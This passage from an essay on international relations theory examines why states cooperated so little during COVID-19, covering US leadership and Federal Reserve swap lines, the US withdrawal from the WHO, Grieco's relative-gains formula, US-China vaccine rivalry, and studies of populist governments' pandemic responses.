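Six months is a short period, and Drezner allowed that the first country to develop a vaccine might gain from it. He also argues that a slow shift towards a world of two great powers, which began before the pandemic, helps explain why states cooperated so little. But a slow shift does not explain well why American behaviour changed almost completely between the Ebola epidemic and COVID-19, since American power did not collapse in that time.

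So the United States seems to have been able but unwilling to lead, and the theory doesn't explain unwillingness. Kindleberger could attribute the American failure of the 1930s to inexperience, because the country had never managed the world economy, but by 2020 it had led for seventy-five years. The cause must lie in American politics or in how the government saw its rivals. Saideman suggests two domestic causes. The president was a unilateralist by conviction, and he did not want fear of a pandemic to hurt the stock market before the November election. The second cause fits the example of the leader who counts only 60 of the 120.

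Saideman also shows how a government unwilling to lead can become unable to. The US government tested few people and wanted the case numbers kept low, so it had no good information to share. Political pressure also damaged the credibility of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on which other countries had relied. He argues that by the time the G7 leaders met online in March, the United States could not have led even if the president had wanted to. Drezner's evidence on power is mostly about money, which is different from the competence that a health emergency requires.

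### The dollar exception

In *Is COVID-19 the end of US hegemony?* (2020), the political scientist Carla Norrlof agrees that the United States failed on health, but argues that it still led in the monetary sphere and that monetary leadership matters more for its position in the world.

Her evidence is the Federal Reserve's swap lines. Banks worldwide borrow in dollars, and in March 2020 they struggled to get them. A foreign central bank cannot print dollars, but under a swap line it can exchange its own currency for dollars from the Federal Reserve. The two agree to reverse the exchange on a set date at the same rate, with interest. Meanwhile, the foreign central bank lends the dollars to its own banks and takes the loss if one of them fails to repay.

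The Federal Reserve already had permanent swap lines with five central banks, and on 15 March it made them cheaper to use. Four days later it opened temporary lines with nine more.

| Central banks | Limit for each |
|---|---|
| Canada, euro area, Japan, Switzerland, United Kingdom | No fixed limit |
| Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden | $60 billion |
| Denmark, New Zealand, Norway | $30 billion |

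The amount outstanding on the swap lines peaked at about $449 billion in late May. Drezner cites the Bank for International Settlements' judgment that the Federal Reserve had acted as the world's lender of last resort and dwarfed the IMF in that role. INET's *Charles Kindleberger the dollar system and financial crises* describes last-resort lending as the swap lines' main purpose now. In the 1960s, they were mostly used to defend fixed exchange rates.

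The swap lines are strong evidence that the United States still had the power to lead, but weaker evidence that it was willing to help others at its own expense. Foreign banks that cannot borrow dollars sell their American assets, which pushes up borrowing costs in the United States, so the Federal Reserve was also protecting the American economy. It earned interest and took little risk, so the United States got a large share of the benefit at almost no cost. Sending masks abroad in April 2020, by contrast, would have meant fewer masks for American hospitals.

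The swap lines were not a global public good either, because the Federal Reserve could choose who got one. All the recipients were rich or fairly large economies. Kindleberger wrote in the 1980s that swaps suited the main financial centres but not indebted developing countries, because lenders could not count on getting their own currency back. At the end of March the Federal Reserve also offered other central banks dollars in exchange for American government bonds, but this helped only those that owned such bonds.

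The Federal Reserve can set up swap lines without approval from the president or Congress, while the White House controlled US policy at the G7, the UN and the WHO. Hegemonic stability theory treats the hegemon as a single actor with one set of interests, but in 2020 the Federal Reserve acted like Kindleberger's leader while the White House declined to lead, as the United States had in 1931. Differences in world power cannot explain this, because both institutions belonged to the same country.

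### The second test: the WHO without the United States

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO. He had begun to withdraw in 2020, but his successor cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect. The second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The United States had been the WHO's largest contributor, paying about $1.28 billion over 2022 and 2023. Its departure makes it possible to observe how other states act when they know that the leader has gone.

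WHO members kept making rules. In May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics, although states cannot sign it until they settle an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. The committee vote was 124 in favour and none against, with 11 abstentions, and the United States took no part. This roughly fits Keohane's argument that existing institutions can sustain cooperation without a dominant state, since the WHO already had a secretariat, a budget and a yearly assembly.

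They replaced much less of the money. The members raised their compulsory dues by 20 per cent, which brings in about $90 million more a year, and China promised $500 million over five years. Even if all the Chinese money is new, the two sums come to $190 million a year, compared with roughly $640 million from the United States. The members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, down from the $5.3 billion originally proposed, and the WHO set about cutting almost a quarter of its staff.

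Snidal's small group therefore appeared, but it covered less than a third of the funding gap. Several European governments were cutting their aid budgets at the same time for their own reasons, so the shortfall does not prove that only a hegemon would have paid. It does suggest that the remaining states valued the WHO enough to keep it running, but not at its old size.

Relying on fewer funders may also change what an organisation does. *The Future of Global Governance and World Order* (Leeds, Mosley and colleagues 2025) introduces fifteen essays on world politics during Trump's second term, whose contributors disagree about how much of the existing order will survive. Some expect trade rules to hold up. Others see institutions keeping their legal form while their purpose changes, as in human rights, where authoritarian governments are gaining influence as the United States withdraws. The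 WHO's purpose could change in a similar way as China provides a growing share of its income.

Hyde and Saunders argue in one of those essays that other states benefit from a leader only if they can rely on its commitments, a requirement that Kindleberger's phrase leaves out. They add that weaker checks on an American president make those commitments less reliable. If that is right, even a willing United States might find it hard to lead. Within five years it gave notice that it would leave the WHO, withdrew that notice, and gave notice again. A health minister deciding whether to build a national laboratory or count on American help has to allow for the chance that the next election will reverse the policy once more.

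## Did rivalry between the United States and China prevent cooperation?

If the United States could have led in 2020 but chose not to, its rivalry with China may be one reason. A government may turn down a project that would help its country if it thinks a dangerous competitor would benefit more. International relations scholars call a state's own benefits its absolute gains, and its benefits compared with a rival's its relative gains.

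### Grieco's formula

The political scientist Joseph Grieco set out the argument in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), responding to Keohane and other scholars who were more hopeful about institutions. He thought they had overlooked that even if every state keeps its promises, one may gain more than another, and nobody will protect the state that gained less if the other later uses its new strength against it. He therefore called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they worry more about falling behind than about getting ahead.

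He expressed this as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is what a state gains from a deal, W is what its partner gains, and k is how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two gains. U is what the deal is worth to the state after accounting for that gap, and the state refuses the deal if U is below zero.

Suppose a deal gives A 3 and B 5. The gap is 2, so the deal is worth 3 − 2k to A.

| k | Value of the deal to A | A's decision |
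|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Accept |
| 1 | 1 | Accept |
| 1.5 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 2 | −1 | Refuse |

A refuses the deal once k exceeds 1.5, even though it would gain 3. B accepts because the gap is in its favour. B can rescue the deal by giving 1 of its 5 to A. Each then gains 4, so A accepts whatever the value of k. Relative gains are therefore partly a distribution problem, and they obstruct cooperation most when the side that gains more cannot share.

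Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to gaps between its own gains and its partner's, to be above zero even between allies. He expected it to be higher when the two states are long-standing adversaries, when the state's power is declining, and when the gain converts easily into power. In 2020 the United States met the first two conditions fairly well in its relations with China, but whether it met the third depends on the gain.

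Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, points out that the formula is milder than Grieco's own words. Grieco wrote that a state will stay out of an arrangement if it expects its partners to gain more than it does. But under the formula, a state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 should still accept if k is 0.7, because the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to it.

Lieshout's other objection, that Grieco ignores what happens to a state that refuses a deal, matters more in a pandemic. A country facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. Suppose that without the deal the disease leaves A and B with a payoff of −4 each. A should then accept as long as 3 − 2k is above −4, which means as long as k is below 3.5. The threshold has more than doubled because refusing is now so much worse for A.

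### When a rival's gain matters

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal (1991) finds that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but much less when there are more. Suppose A is one of five states and compares itself with the average of the other four. If only A and B make the deal, A gains 3 and the others gain 1.25 on average. A gains more than the average, so it accepts at any value of k.

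This holds only if A cares equally about all four other states. If A compares itself only with B, the gap is still 2 and the other three states make no difference. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that Snidal's result rests on two implicit and inaccurate assumptions. Snidal accepts that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are central, as was largely the case in vaccine development in 2020.

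Snidal also finds that relative gains matter much less if the original situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. The quarantine game from the first section can test this, because A has no reason to cheat if B acts. If both countries run a quarantine, each comes out 2 ahead. If A abandons its quarantine after B has started one, A gets 0 and B loses 5, which is worth 5k to a jealous A. A will therefore abandon B if k is above 0.4, which is a low threshold. If the disease is deadlier and the benefit of two quarantines doubles, each country comes out 9 ahead and the threshold rises to 1.8. In this example, rivalry is a serious obstacle to joint action against a mild disease and a smaller one against a severe disease.

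Grieco's formula treats k, the concern for relative gains, as part of what states want. Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) instead uses a game-theoretic model to trace it to the constraints states face. In this model, a rival's larger gain matters when the rival could profitably use it to attack. If war is too costly to be worth fighting, the gap does no harm and states can cooperate. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) concludes that scholars had confused cause and effect, and that states' security explains how much they care about relative gains.

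One can think of k in the formula as the chance that B will use its lead multiplied by the harm each unit of the lead would do. If the chance is 10 per cent and the harm is 5 per unit, k is 0.5 and A should take the deal. Defined this way, k can differ between a vaccine patent and a fall in infections, even between the same two rivals.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated the matter in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco said that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case, and Snidal offered a further proof that did not need those assumptions. Grieco preferred Powell's model but said it left out other reasons for caring about relative gains. The political scientist James Fearon later included one such reason in his model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), in which military strength also helps a state get its way in disputes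 that never reach war. On that view, a rival's gain can hurt a state even without war, so Powell's condition is easier to meet than it first appears.

### Which pandemic gains could become power?

Most of what the United States and China could have gained from working together would have been hard to use against each other.

| Gain | Could a rival turn it into power? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer infections | Hardly | Healthy people in one country are no threat to another, and they spread less disease |
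| Outbreak data and trial results | Hardly | Everyone has them once someone publishes them |
| Earlier economic recovery | Yes, slowly | Military power rests on the economy, though a recovered rival also buys more imports |
| Vaccine technology | Yes | The same methods can make other drugs, and the producer decides who gets doses first |
| Prestige | Partly | It can win influence over third countries, but only one state can come first |

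Governments competed over vaccine research. In July 2020 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers whose targets included firms working on COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. That month, Britain, Canada and the United States also accused Russian intelligence of similar attacks.

Recovery is a less obvious case. China's economy grew by about 2 per cent in 2020 while the American economy shrank, so the United States lost ground even without a deal. China had controlled the virus at home and the United States had not, and not cooperating did nothing to close that gap. An American president who cared only about relative gains would have had good reason to want better information and advice from any country that had contained the virus, including China.

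The Brookings policy brief *A modern tragedy?* listed six areas in which the two powers should have cooperated: best practices for containing the virus, vaccine development, preparations for manufacturing and distributing vaccines, help for the poorest countries, debt and famine, and keeping trade open. Vaccine development and manufacturing clearly meet Powell's condition, and trade may do so, but sharing advice and feeding poor countries do not. As G20 members, both powers took part in the group's suspension of debt payments for the poorest countries. They did little joint work in the other areas, even where neither had much to fear.

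### The evidence for rivalry

Relations between the United States and China were bad before the virus appeared. The US National Security Strategy of 2017 described China as a strategic competitor, and a trade war began in 2018. According to Reuters, the CDC had cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14 by early 2020. This left fewer Americans there to hear about an outbreak early. Budget decisions may explain some of that cut.

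Busby (2020), in *What International Relations Tells Us about COVID-19*, recalls that the United States and China cooperated on the financial crisis, climate change and Ebola under President Obama. Their views of each other then worsened quickly. A theory in which k can rise explains this contrast with earlier years better than one based only on the size of the largest state.

The United States explicitly cited China in some of its refusals to cooperate. When it declined to join COVAX in September 2020, a White House spokesman said that it would not accept constraints from organisations under the influence of "the corrupt World Health Organization and China". Busby notes that neither country took part in the April 2020 launch of the partnership to which COVAX belonged. Their quarrel over the Security Council's ceasefire resolution also suggests that rivalry hindered cooperation.

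But the United States reversed its refusal to join COVAX while the rivalry continued. President Biden announced in January 2021 that the country would join, and soon promised $4 billion, although China had joined the previous October. He also kept most of Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods and continued to call China the main competitor of the United States. Since the rivalry had hardly changed, the change of government must have mattered more to this decision.

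### Power or status?

The quarrel can also be read as a competition for status, meaning recognition by others as the more capable or more admirable state, without much thought of how to use it. This motive is easy to confuse with fear of a rival's power because both make a state care about its relative position, but they lead to different behaviour. A state that fears a rival's power can be expected to keep valuable technology from it and accept any help that makes itself stronger, whereas a state that wants status can be expected to give visibly to other countries, for example by putting its flag on the boxes, and to avoid being seen to need the rival's help.

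China's choice of vaccines is the best available test of whether rivalry prevented cooperation. In March 2020 the Chinese company Fosun agreed with the German firm BioNTech to develop and sell BioNTech's mRNA vaccine in China. Hong Kong and Macau used it, but the mainland never approved it for its general population, even when China abandoned its strict controls in December 2022 and infections surged among elderly people, many of whom had not had a booster. Three doses of the Chinese vaccines protected well against death, but after two doses the mRNA vaccines protected better.

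Concern about relative gains does not explain well why China never approved the BioNTech vaccine for general use on the mainland. A German company invented the vaccine, a Chinese company held the local rights, and a healthier China would have been a stronger one. The decision makes more sense if the government did not want to admit that foreigners had made a better vaccine. But it may also have wanted to protect Chinese manufacturers or avoid depending on foreign supplies, so the evidence that concern for status drove the decision is only suggestive.

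Busby writes that concern about relative gains should be weaker in public health because inaction does so much damage, and for that reason he calls the lack of cooperation "somewhat puzzling." He adds that competition for influence might even lead great powers to supply more public goods, but that states can also use other countries' dependence on them to extract benefits.

### The trade deal and the allies

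On 15 January 2020, eight days before China locked down Wuhan, the two governments signed a trade agreement. China promised to buy a total of $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels, and the United States cut some of its tariffs. Both governments kept the agreement through the worst months of the pandemic, and their officials reaffirmed it in August 2020 while their leaders were accusing each other over the origin of the virus.

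The trade agreement between the United States and China is evidence against the view that rivalry made cooperation impossible. Trade increases wealth, which pays for armies, so if fear of the other side's gains had determined every decision, the agreement should have collapsed before an exchange of epidemiologists did. The agreement may even have discouraged cooperation on health. *The international politics of COVID-19* (The World) cites Drezner's point that early in the pandemic the Trump administration pursued the deal rather than pressing China on public health. In late January the president publicly thanked China for its efforts and transparency. At that stage Washington was willing to work with a rival but gave health a low priority.

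Grieco could reply that the deal was lopsided. China accepted purchase targets and the United States did not, and most American tariffs on Chinese goods stayed in place. If Washington believed it had gained more than Beijing, the formula predicts that it would sign whatever the value of k. China's purchases then fell far short of the targets, partly because the pandemic disrupted trade, but the United States did not abandon the agreement. The deal therefore doesn't refute the theory of relative gains, though it does rule out the simpler claim that the two governments could not keep any bargain in 2020. It also suggests that they could make one when each saw a benefit at home, such as farm exports in an American election year.

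In the spring of 2020, allies often did not cooperate much better than adversaries, which is evidence against the view that fear of a rival's power caused the breakdown. France and Germany held back supplies from Italy. In April the Trump administration asked the manufacturer 3M to stop exporting respirators to Canada, a military ally of the United States. The administration also reputedly tried to persuade scientists from Germany, another ally, to relocate and make a vaccine only for Americans, which Busby cites as an extreme example of zero-sum thinking.

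The post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* offers an explanation that does not depend on rivalry. When a fixed quantity is divided, gains are always relative, because a larger share for one side means a smaller share for the other, whether or not the other side is a threat. Scarcity explains the hoarding of goods in 2020 better than fear of the other side's power does, but rivalry better explains the disputes between the United States and China inside the WHO and the Security Council.

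### Vaccine diplomacy

Rivals can compete by withholding aid or by giving it, which Busby calls "competitive generosity". During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox while trying to outdo each other. China began giving medical aid early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and some 82 countries had reportedly received it by April 2020. Once vaccines existed, four governments used them in their foreign policy.

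| Supplier | Doses sent abroad | Terms | Main destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | More than 2 billion by early 2022, on its government's count | Mostly sold | Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and other middle-income countries |
| India | About 66 million by May 2021, on its foreign ministry's count | 54 per cent sold, 30 per cent through COVAX, 16 per cent given | Gifts to neighbours first, then sales and COVAX doses worldwide |
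| Russia | Far fewer than the hundreds of millions that buyers had ordered | Mostly sold | Argentina, Hungary and others |
| United States | Nearly 700 million by 2023 | Donated, mostly through COVAX | More than 110 countries, mainly poorer ones |

Vaccine sales depended more on money and availability than on political alignment. Turkey, a NATO member, relied on Chinese vaccine early in 2021, and so did Chile, which has close ties with Washington. They bought it because China was willing to sell while the United States was keeping almost all its doses at home. Hungary used Chinese and Russian vaccines before the EU's regulator had approved either. In Slovakia, a secret order for Russia's Sputnik V forced the prime minister to resign in March 2021.

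China's donations were more political. Nearly all the countries that received them early on had joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, but this is weak evidence of favouritism because about 140 countries had joined. Cases involving Taiwan are stronger evidence. Paraguay, which recognises Taiwan and not Beijing, said in March 2021 that intermediaries had offered it Chinese doses if it switched recognition. China denied this. Nicaragua switched recognition to Beijing in December 2021, and Chinese vaccines arrived within days.

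India's first vaccine gifts went to Bhutan and the Maldives, followed soon afterwards by Bangladesh and Nepal. These are poor or small neighbours where India competes with China for influence, so either need or alignment could explain the gifts. When infections rose sharply at home in the spring of 2021, India halted most of its vaccine exports despite its rivalry with China.

The United States sent about three quarters of its first 25 million donated doses through COVAX, which allocated vaccine largely by population. It chose where the rest went. South Korea received a million doses for people connected with its armed forces, although it could afford its own. Taiwan was first due to get 750,000 doses but received 2.5 million in June 2021, after its government had accused Beijing of obstructing its vaccine purchases. Taiwan needed the doses because it had an outbreak and few vaccines, but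 larger and poorer countries with worse outbreaks got less per person.

Rivalry probably increased the total supply of vaccines. In May 2021, when President Biden announced that the United States would share 80 million doses, he mentioned the talk of Russia and China gaining influence through vaccines. Two months earlier, the United States, India, Japan and Australia had announced a plan to produce up to a billion doses in India for Asian and Pacific countries, widely seen as a response to China. Donors also had health reasons to share, and nobody can tell how much they would have given without a competitor. The competition did little for the places with the fewest doses. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten Africans was fully vaccinated.

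Both rivals supplied vaccines to the Philippines. China's Sinovac provided most of the country's first doses in March 2021, and American donations followed in the summer. In July President Rodrigo Duterte dropped his threat to end the agreement that allows American troops to train there, and he later said he had done so partly in return for the American vaccines. So prestige and doses could be turned into military advantage, as Powell's condition requires. But in 2024 Reuters reported that the American military had also run a secret social media campaign, from 2020 into 2021, to make Filipinos distrust Sinovac's vaccine and other Chinese medical aid. A senior US defence official acknowledged the campaign, which was still running when Sinovac's vaccine was the main one Filipinos could get.

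## Were nationalist-populist governments the cause?

Rivalry between Washington and Beijing does not explain why friendly governments failed to help one another, or why American policy on COVAX changed with the president. Many observers in 2020 instead looked for an explanation in the leaders themselves. By early June the four countries with the most reported infections were the United States, Brazil, Russia and Britain, and commentators described all four countries' leaders as populists. These leaders seemed hostile to experts and to international commitments, but the evidence that they weakened the global response is more limited than the headlines suggested.

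### Populism and nationalism

Most scholars define populism as the belief that society consists of a pure people and a corrupt elite, and that politics should carry out the people's will. They call it a "thin" ideology because it contains no view on taxes, trade or vaccines. Populists take those views from a fuller "host" ideology, which may be socialist, conservative or libertarian.

Nationalists put loyalty to the nation above other loyalties, and exclusionary nationalists also treat foreigners and minorities as a threat. Nationalism combines easily with populism, because a politician can define "the people" as everyone who belongs to the nation. A government can still have one without the other. China's rulers are nationalists but hardly populists, since they are themselves the elite. Left-wing populists in Latin America have often directed their anger at the rich, at home and abroad,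 rather than at migrants.

The political scientist Jon Pevehouse used this distinction in 2020. He argued that international relations had no ready-made theory of how populists affect cooperation, and he proposed three mechanisms.

He first considers how international organisations can influence a government by informing its voters. For example, an American president's popularity tends to rise when the UN Security Council approves a military action, partly because voters take the approval as a sign that the action is justified. Populist voters see such bodies as part of the elite, so they ignore what they say even when it would suit them. Their leaders then lose little by ignoring it too, and criticism from abroad may even help them at home.

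Delegating authority to international bodies is another obstacle for populists. Governments that cooperate usually give up some freedom to set their own policy, which scholars call a sovereignty cost. A populist believes that only the people's own representatives may govern, and that officials in Geneva or Brussels therefore have no right to decide anything, however sensible their decisions. Pevehouse therefore expects populists to prefer deals with one other government, which are easier to control.

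Finally, populists worry about who gains from cooperation. They assume that the elites who negotiate an agreement will keep the benefits for themselves, and may reject it even if it would make their own supporters better off. Populists who are also nationalists resent what foreigners gain, which corresponds to a high k in Grieco's formula, where k measures sensitivity to gaps in gains.

| Mechanism | Belief behind it | Expected conduct in a pandemic |
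|---|---|---|
| Information | Populism | Ignores WHO advice and shrugs off its criticism |
| Delegation | Populism, reinforced by nationalism | Refuses joint purchasing, inspections and binding rules |
| Distribution | Populism for gains at home, nationalism for gains abroad | Will not fund COVAX or share doses while its own citizens go without |

Pevehouse offered these as hypotheses, and some of the research he cites counts against them. In a survey experiment in five European countries, people objected to an international court's ruling mainly because they disliked the result, and much less because it had overruled a national court. It is also unclear whether leaders follow voters' opinions or shape them. Americans of both parties broadly supported the WHO before 2020, and its popularity fell after President Trump turned against it.

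### Deaths and policies at home

*Populism and COVID-19* (Bayerlein, Boese and colleagues, 2021) compared 42 countries week by week through 2020. It classified 11 governments as populist: Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary, India, Israel, Mexico, Poland, Slovakia, Turkey, Britain and the United States. Its main measure was excess mortality, the percentage by which deaths exceed the average of the previous five years.

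Average excess mortality was 17.6 per cent under populist governments and 8.2 per cent under the others. The gap was about 8 percentage points after controlling for differences between regions and weeks, with a margin of error of roughly 5 points. It was about 7 points after controlling for wealth, health systems, inequality and age structure instead of region. The mortality data did not include India and covered only Istanbul in Turkey.

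The researchers suggest that the gap arose because populist governments did less to contain the virus and because citizens took fewer precautions when their leaders played down the danger. The evidence for these reasons is weaker than the evidence on deaths. They measured policy with an Oxford University index that runs from 0 to 100 and rises as governments close schools, test people and restrict gatherings. The populist governments scored higher on this index than the others. The researchers thought some of these measures served to consolidate power, so they subtracted each government's score for violating democratic standards during the pandemic. The populist average then fell below the average for other governments, at 37.6 against 44.4.

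This adjustment is hard to accept as a measure of disease control, because closing a school slows infection just as well if the government is also harassing journalists. Suppose one government scores 70 for its measures and 30 for its violations, and another scores 50 and 5. After the subtraction, the stricter government has 40 and the laxer one 45. A stronger response can easily go with more deaths, since a government with full hospitals has more reason to impose strict rules. Bayerlein and colleagues thought this pattern meant the raw scores must be misleading.

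Their measure of public behaviour has a similar problem. People's movements, taken from mobile phone data, hardly differed between the two groups of countries. The difference appeared when the researchers multiplied movement by the share of virus tests that came back positive, which rises with the outbreak. They acknowledge this overlap and describe their results as correlations, not proof that populists caused the deaths.

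Other evidence suggests that populists' responses varied a good deal. The Tony Blair Institute's *Pandemic Populism* (2020) found that 12 of the 17 populist leaders in power that August had taken the virus seriously, though some used it as an excuse to take excessive powers or pursue opponents. According to *Populist radical right and the pandemic*, some populist governments coped fairly well with the first wave.

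Panizza, Szikra and colleagues (2025), in *How populists governed the COVID-19 pandemic*, examined this variety in Brazil, Hungary, Mexico, Poland, Russia and Turkey. They built one index of how populist each government's conduct was and another of its social policy response, then compared the two. They conclude that populism explains "the politics rather than the policies" of these governments. It shaped how leaders made decisions and whom they attacked, but not how much help they gave the unemployed.

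These findings concern domestic policy and show very little about international cooperation. A government can mishandle its own outbreak and still pay generously into COVAX. The Oxford index also includes international travel controls, so a government that closed its border against WHO advice raised its score. At most, the domestic evidence makes one step in Pevehouse's argument more plausible, because leaders who dismiss their own epidemiologists are unlikely to defer to foreign ones.

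### Did nationalists copy one another?

If nationalist governments dismissed the WHO's guidance, they may have followed each other instead. Givens and Mistur (2020), in *The Sincerest Form of Flattery*, tested this with daily data on 196 countries from January to mid-July 2020 and expert ratings of how far each government relies on nationalism to justify its rule. For each nationalist government, they measured how strict the others' policies were on a given day, giving more weight to governments with similar ratings, and checked whether its own policies moved the same way a day later.

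Governments tended to adopt stricter COVID-19 measures when other governments did. A rise of 10 points in the other governments' weighted strictness went with a rise of about 1.8 points in a government's own score on the Oxford strictness index. The effect shrank to about 0.7 points once the analysis also allowed for copying among neighbours, trading partners, countries with similar political systems and countries with related languages, which left only 77 countries with enough data. Neighbours also influenced one another, while trade, political system and language made no clear difference.

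This may not have been copying at all. Almost every government tightened its rules within a few weeks in March 2020, so strictness would have risen together in any group of countries, whether or not they copied each other. Givens and Mistur admit that such shifts over time, and the structure of their data, may have exaggerated the effect. They also interpret the pattern as governments copying each other instead of following science, but *Policy diffusion theory, evidence-informed public health, and public health political science*, a review of 39 studies, classes this as an interpretation that they did not test.

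Copying was not unique to nationalists either. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, a Stockholm School of Economics summary of research on wealthy countries, reports that strong democracies were slower to introduce restrictions but more likely to follow nearby countries. On Welsh's scale, copying counts only as diffusion, and Givens and Mistur themselves say that it need not imply cooperation.

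They did find signs of personal favours between leaders. When President Trump banned travel from 26 European countries in March 2020, he exempted Britain and praised its handling of the virus, although it had more cases than many of the countries he included. The exemption lasted only a few days.

### Who closed their borders first?

Border restrictions are a better test because a common rule existed. On 30 January 2020 the WHO advised against any limits on travel or trade, and on 29 February it conceded that some might help temporarily. A government that restricted travel between those dates was going against clear advice from a body it had agreed to consult. By the end of February, 125 of the 196 states bound by the IHR had restricted travel, counting quarantines and visa limits as well as outright bans.

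Nationalist governments were more likely to have imposed border restrictions by then. With wealth, health capacity, distance from Wuhan and other differences held constant, a government more nationalist than three quarters of the world's was 18.5 percentage points more likely to have done so than one less nationalist than three quarters. The more nationalist government was also slower to follow with a stay-at-home order. This fits a government that wants to present the disease as a foreign threat, since closing the border is visible and puts the burden mainly on people who cannot vote there.

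Having a populist leader made no significant difference after controlling for nationalism. This is hard to reconcile with the information mechanism, which should make populists of every kind more likely to disregard the WHO. Nationalism mainly affected how quickly states imposed restrictions, since every state had imposed at least one by the end of March.

### Three populists abroad

Presidents Donald Trump of the United States and Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil are the usual examples, because they sounded alike. Both played down the virus and promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine without good evidence. Their foreign policies were less alike. Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the WHO, while Bolsonaro threatened to do the same but never did. Trump stayed out of COVAX, whereas Brazil joined in September 2020 but ordered only enough vaccine for 10 per cent of its people,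 the smallest share on offer.

Trump and Bolsonaro did cooperate with each other. In May 2020 the United States sent Brazil two million doses of hydroxychloroquine, and the two governments announced joint research on the drug. Pevehouse expects this kind of bilateral deal between like-minded leaders. But a week earlier, Trump had barred most travellers from Brazil.

Bolsonaro most clearly refused to cooperate over a vaccine from the Chinese company Sinovac. A research institute owned by the state of São Paulo had arranged to test and produce it. In October 2020 Bolsonaro overruled his health minister and said that Brazil would not buy it. São Paulo's governor, a political rival, went ahead with the vaccine, and it was the first one Brazil used when it began vaccinating in January 2021. Hostility to foreigners and to expert advice obstructed cooperation here but did not stop it, because Brazil's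 states could make their own arrangements.

Panizza and Sazo (2026), in *Populist governance and populism's host ideology in the fight against COVID-19*, compare Bolsonaro with Andrés Manuel López Obrador, Mexico's left-wing populist president. The two countries are suited to comparison because both are large federations with similar incomes, and both presidents won office in 2018. Panizza and Sazo treat two habits as populist: turning every decision into a fight between the people and their enemies, and concentrating decisions in the leader while overriding officials and procedures. The host ideology determines who "the people" are. For López Obrador they were the poor and excluded, and for Bolsonaro they included evangelical Christians, farmers and the security forces.

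Panizza and Sazo study domestic health policy, but the contrast is at least as great in foreign policy. Mexico never closed its airports to foreigners. In April 2020 it drafted a UN General Assembly resolution calling for fair access to medicines and vaccines, which 179 countries co-sponsored. Sponsoring a resolution requires little of a government, and Mexico stood to gain from any sharing of vaccines, but its populist president, who mistrusted experts and elites, was still asking an international body to do more. Ideology and national interest therefore seem to predict foreign policy better than populism does.

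### Governments that do not fit

This explanation leaves out many of the governments that restricted exports in spring 2020. If the Tony Blair Institute was right that 17 populists were in power that August, at least 60 of the 80 countries and territories with restrictions had other kinds of government, even if every populist imposed one. France and Germany both restricted exports, and their leaders were among the most internationally minded in Europe.

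Vaccine purchases show the same thing. These are the approximate totals by early 2021, including options to buy more.

| Buyer | Populist government in Bayerlein and colleagues' coding? | Doses secured | Doses per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Some members | 2.3 billion | 5 |
| Britain | Yes | Over 400 million | 6 |
| Canada | No | 400 million | 10 |

Canada, led by the liberal internationalist Justin Trudeau, had reserved more vaccine doses per person than any other country, although ordering several kinds was prudent. In February 2021 it was also the only G7 country due to receive doses from COVAX's first allocation. It had paid for those doses and was entitled to them, but poorer countries had few other sources.

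The EU is a difficult case for this explanation because its 27 governments, including nationalist-populist ones in Hungary and Poland, let the European Commission buy vaccines for them all and shared the doses largely by population. Pevehouse's reasoning implies that nationalist-populist governments should resist such delegation, but these governments accepted a great deal of it, presumably because the Commission could get them vaccines sooner or more cheaply. Hungary later opted out of one EU contract.

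The EU then restricted vaccine exports. In January 2021 AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish company, said it would deliver far fewer doses to the EU than planned. On 29 January the Commission introduced an export-authorisation scheme, which required companies with EU contracts to get a member state's permission to send vaccine abroad. In early March Italy blocked the export of 250,000 doses to Australia, on the grounds that Australia had few cases and the EU was short of vaccine. Later that month the Commission told member states to consider also whether the destination country was restricting its own exports and how many of its people it had already vaccinated. This was aimed largely at Britain, which had received about 10 million doses from EU factories and, the Commission complained, had sent none back.

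The scheme blocked few exports. By 24 March member states had approved about 380 requests, covering 43 million doses, and refused one. Supplies for COVAX and for poorer countries were exempt, and by October more than a billion doses had left the EU. The scheme is still evidence of attitudes, because a shortage at home and governments' anger about missing deliveries were enough to produce it, even though the Commission was among the strongest supporters of COVAX and has no nationalist electorate of its own.

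Boris Johnson's government in Britain acted only partly as the theory predicts. It declined to join the EU's vaccine purchasing scheme in July 2020, partly because it would have had no say in decisions and could not have negotiated separately with the same companies. This looks like reluctance to give up sovereignty, though a non-populist government might have had the same objections. But Britain was also one of COVAX's largest early donors, promising £548 million, and it hosted a summit that raised $8.8 billion for Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries.

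India, under the Hindu nationalist prime minister Narendra Modi, is the most instructive exception. It began giving vaccine to its neighbours on 20 January 2021, four days after starting its own vaccination campaign, under a programme called Vaccine Maitri ("vaccine friendship"). Most of the doses came from the Serum Institute of India, a private company that made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence and was COVAX's main early supplier. In late March an Indian diplomat told the UN that India had supplied more doses to the world than it had given to its own people.

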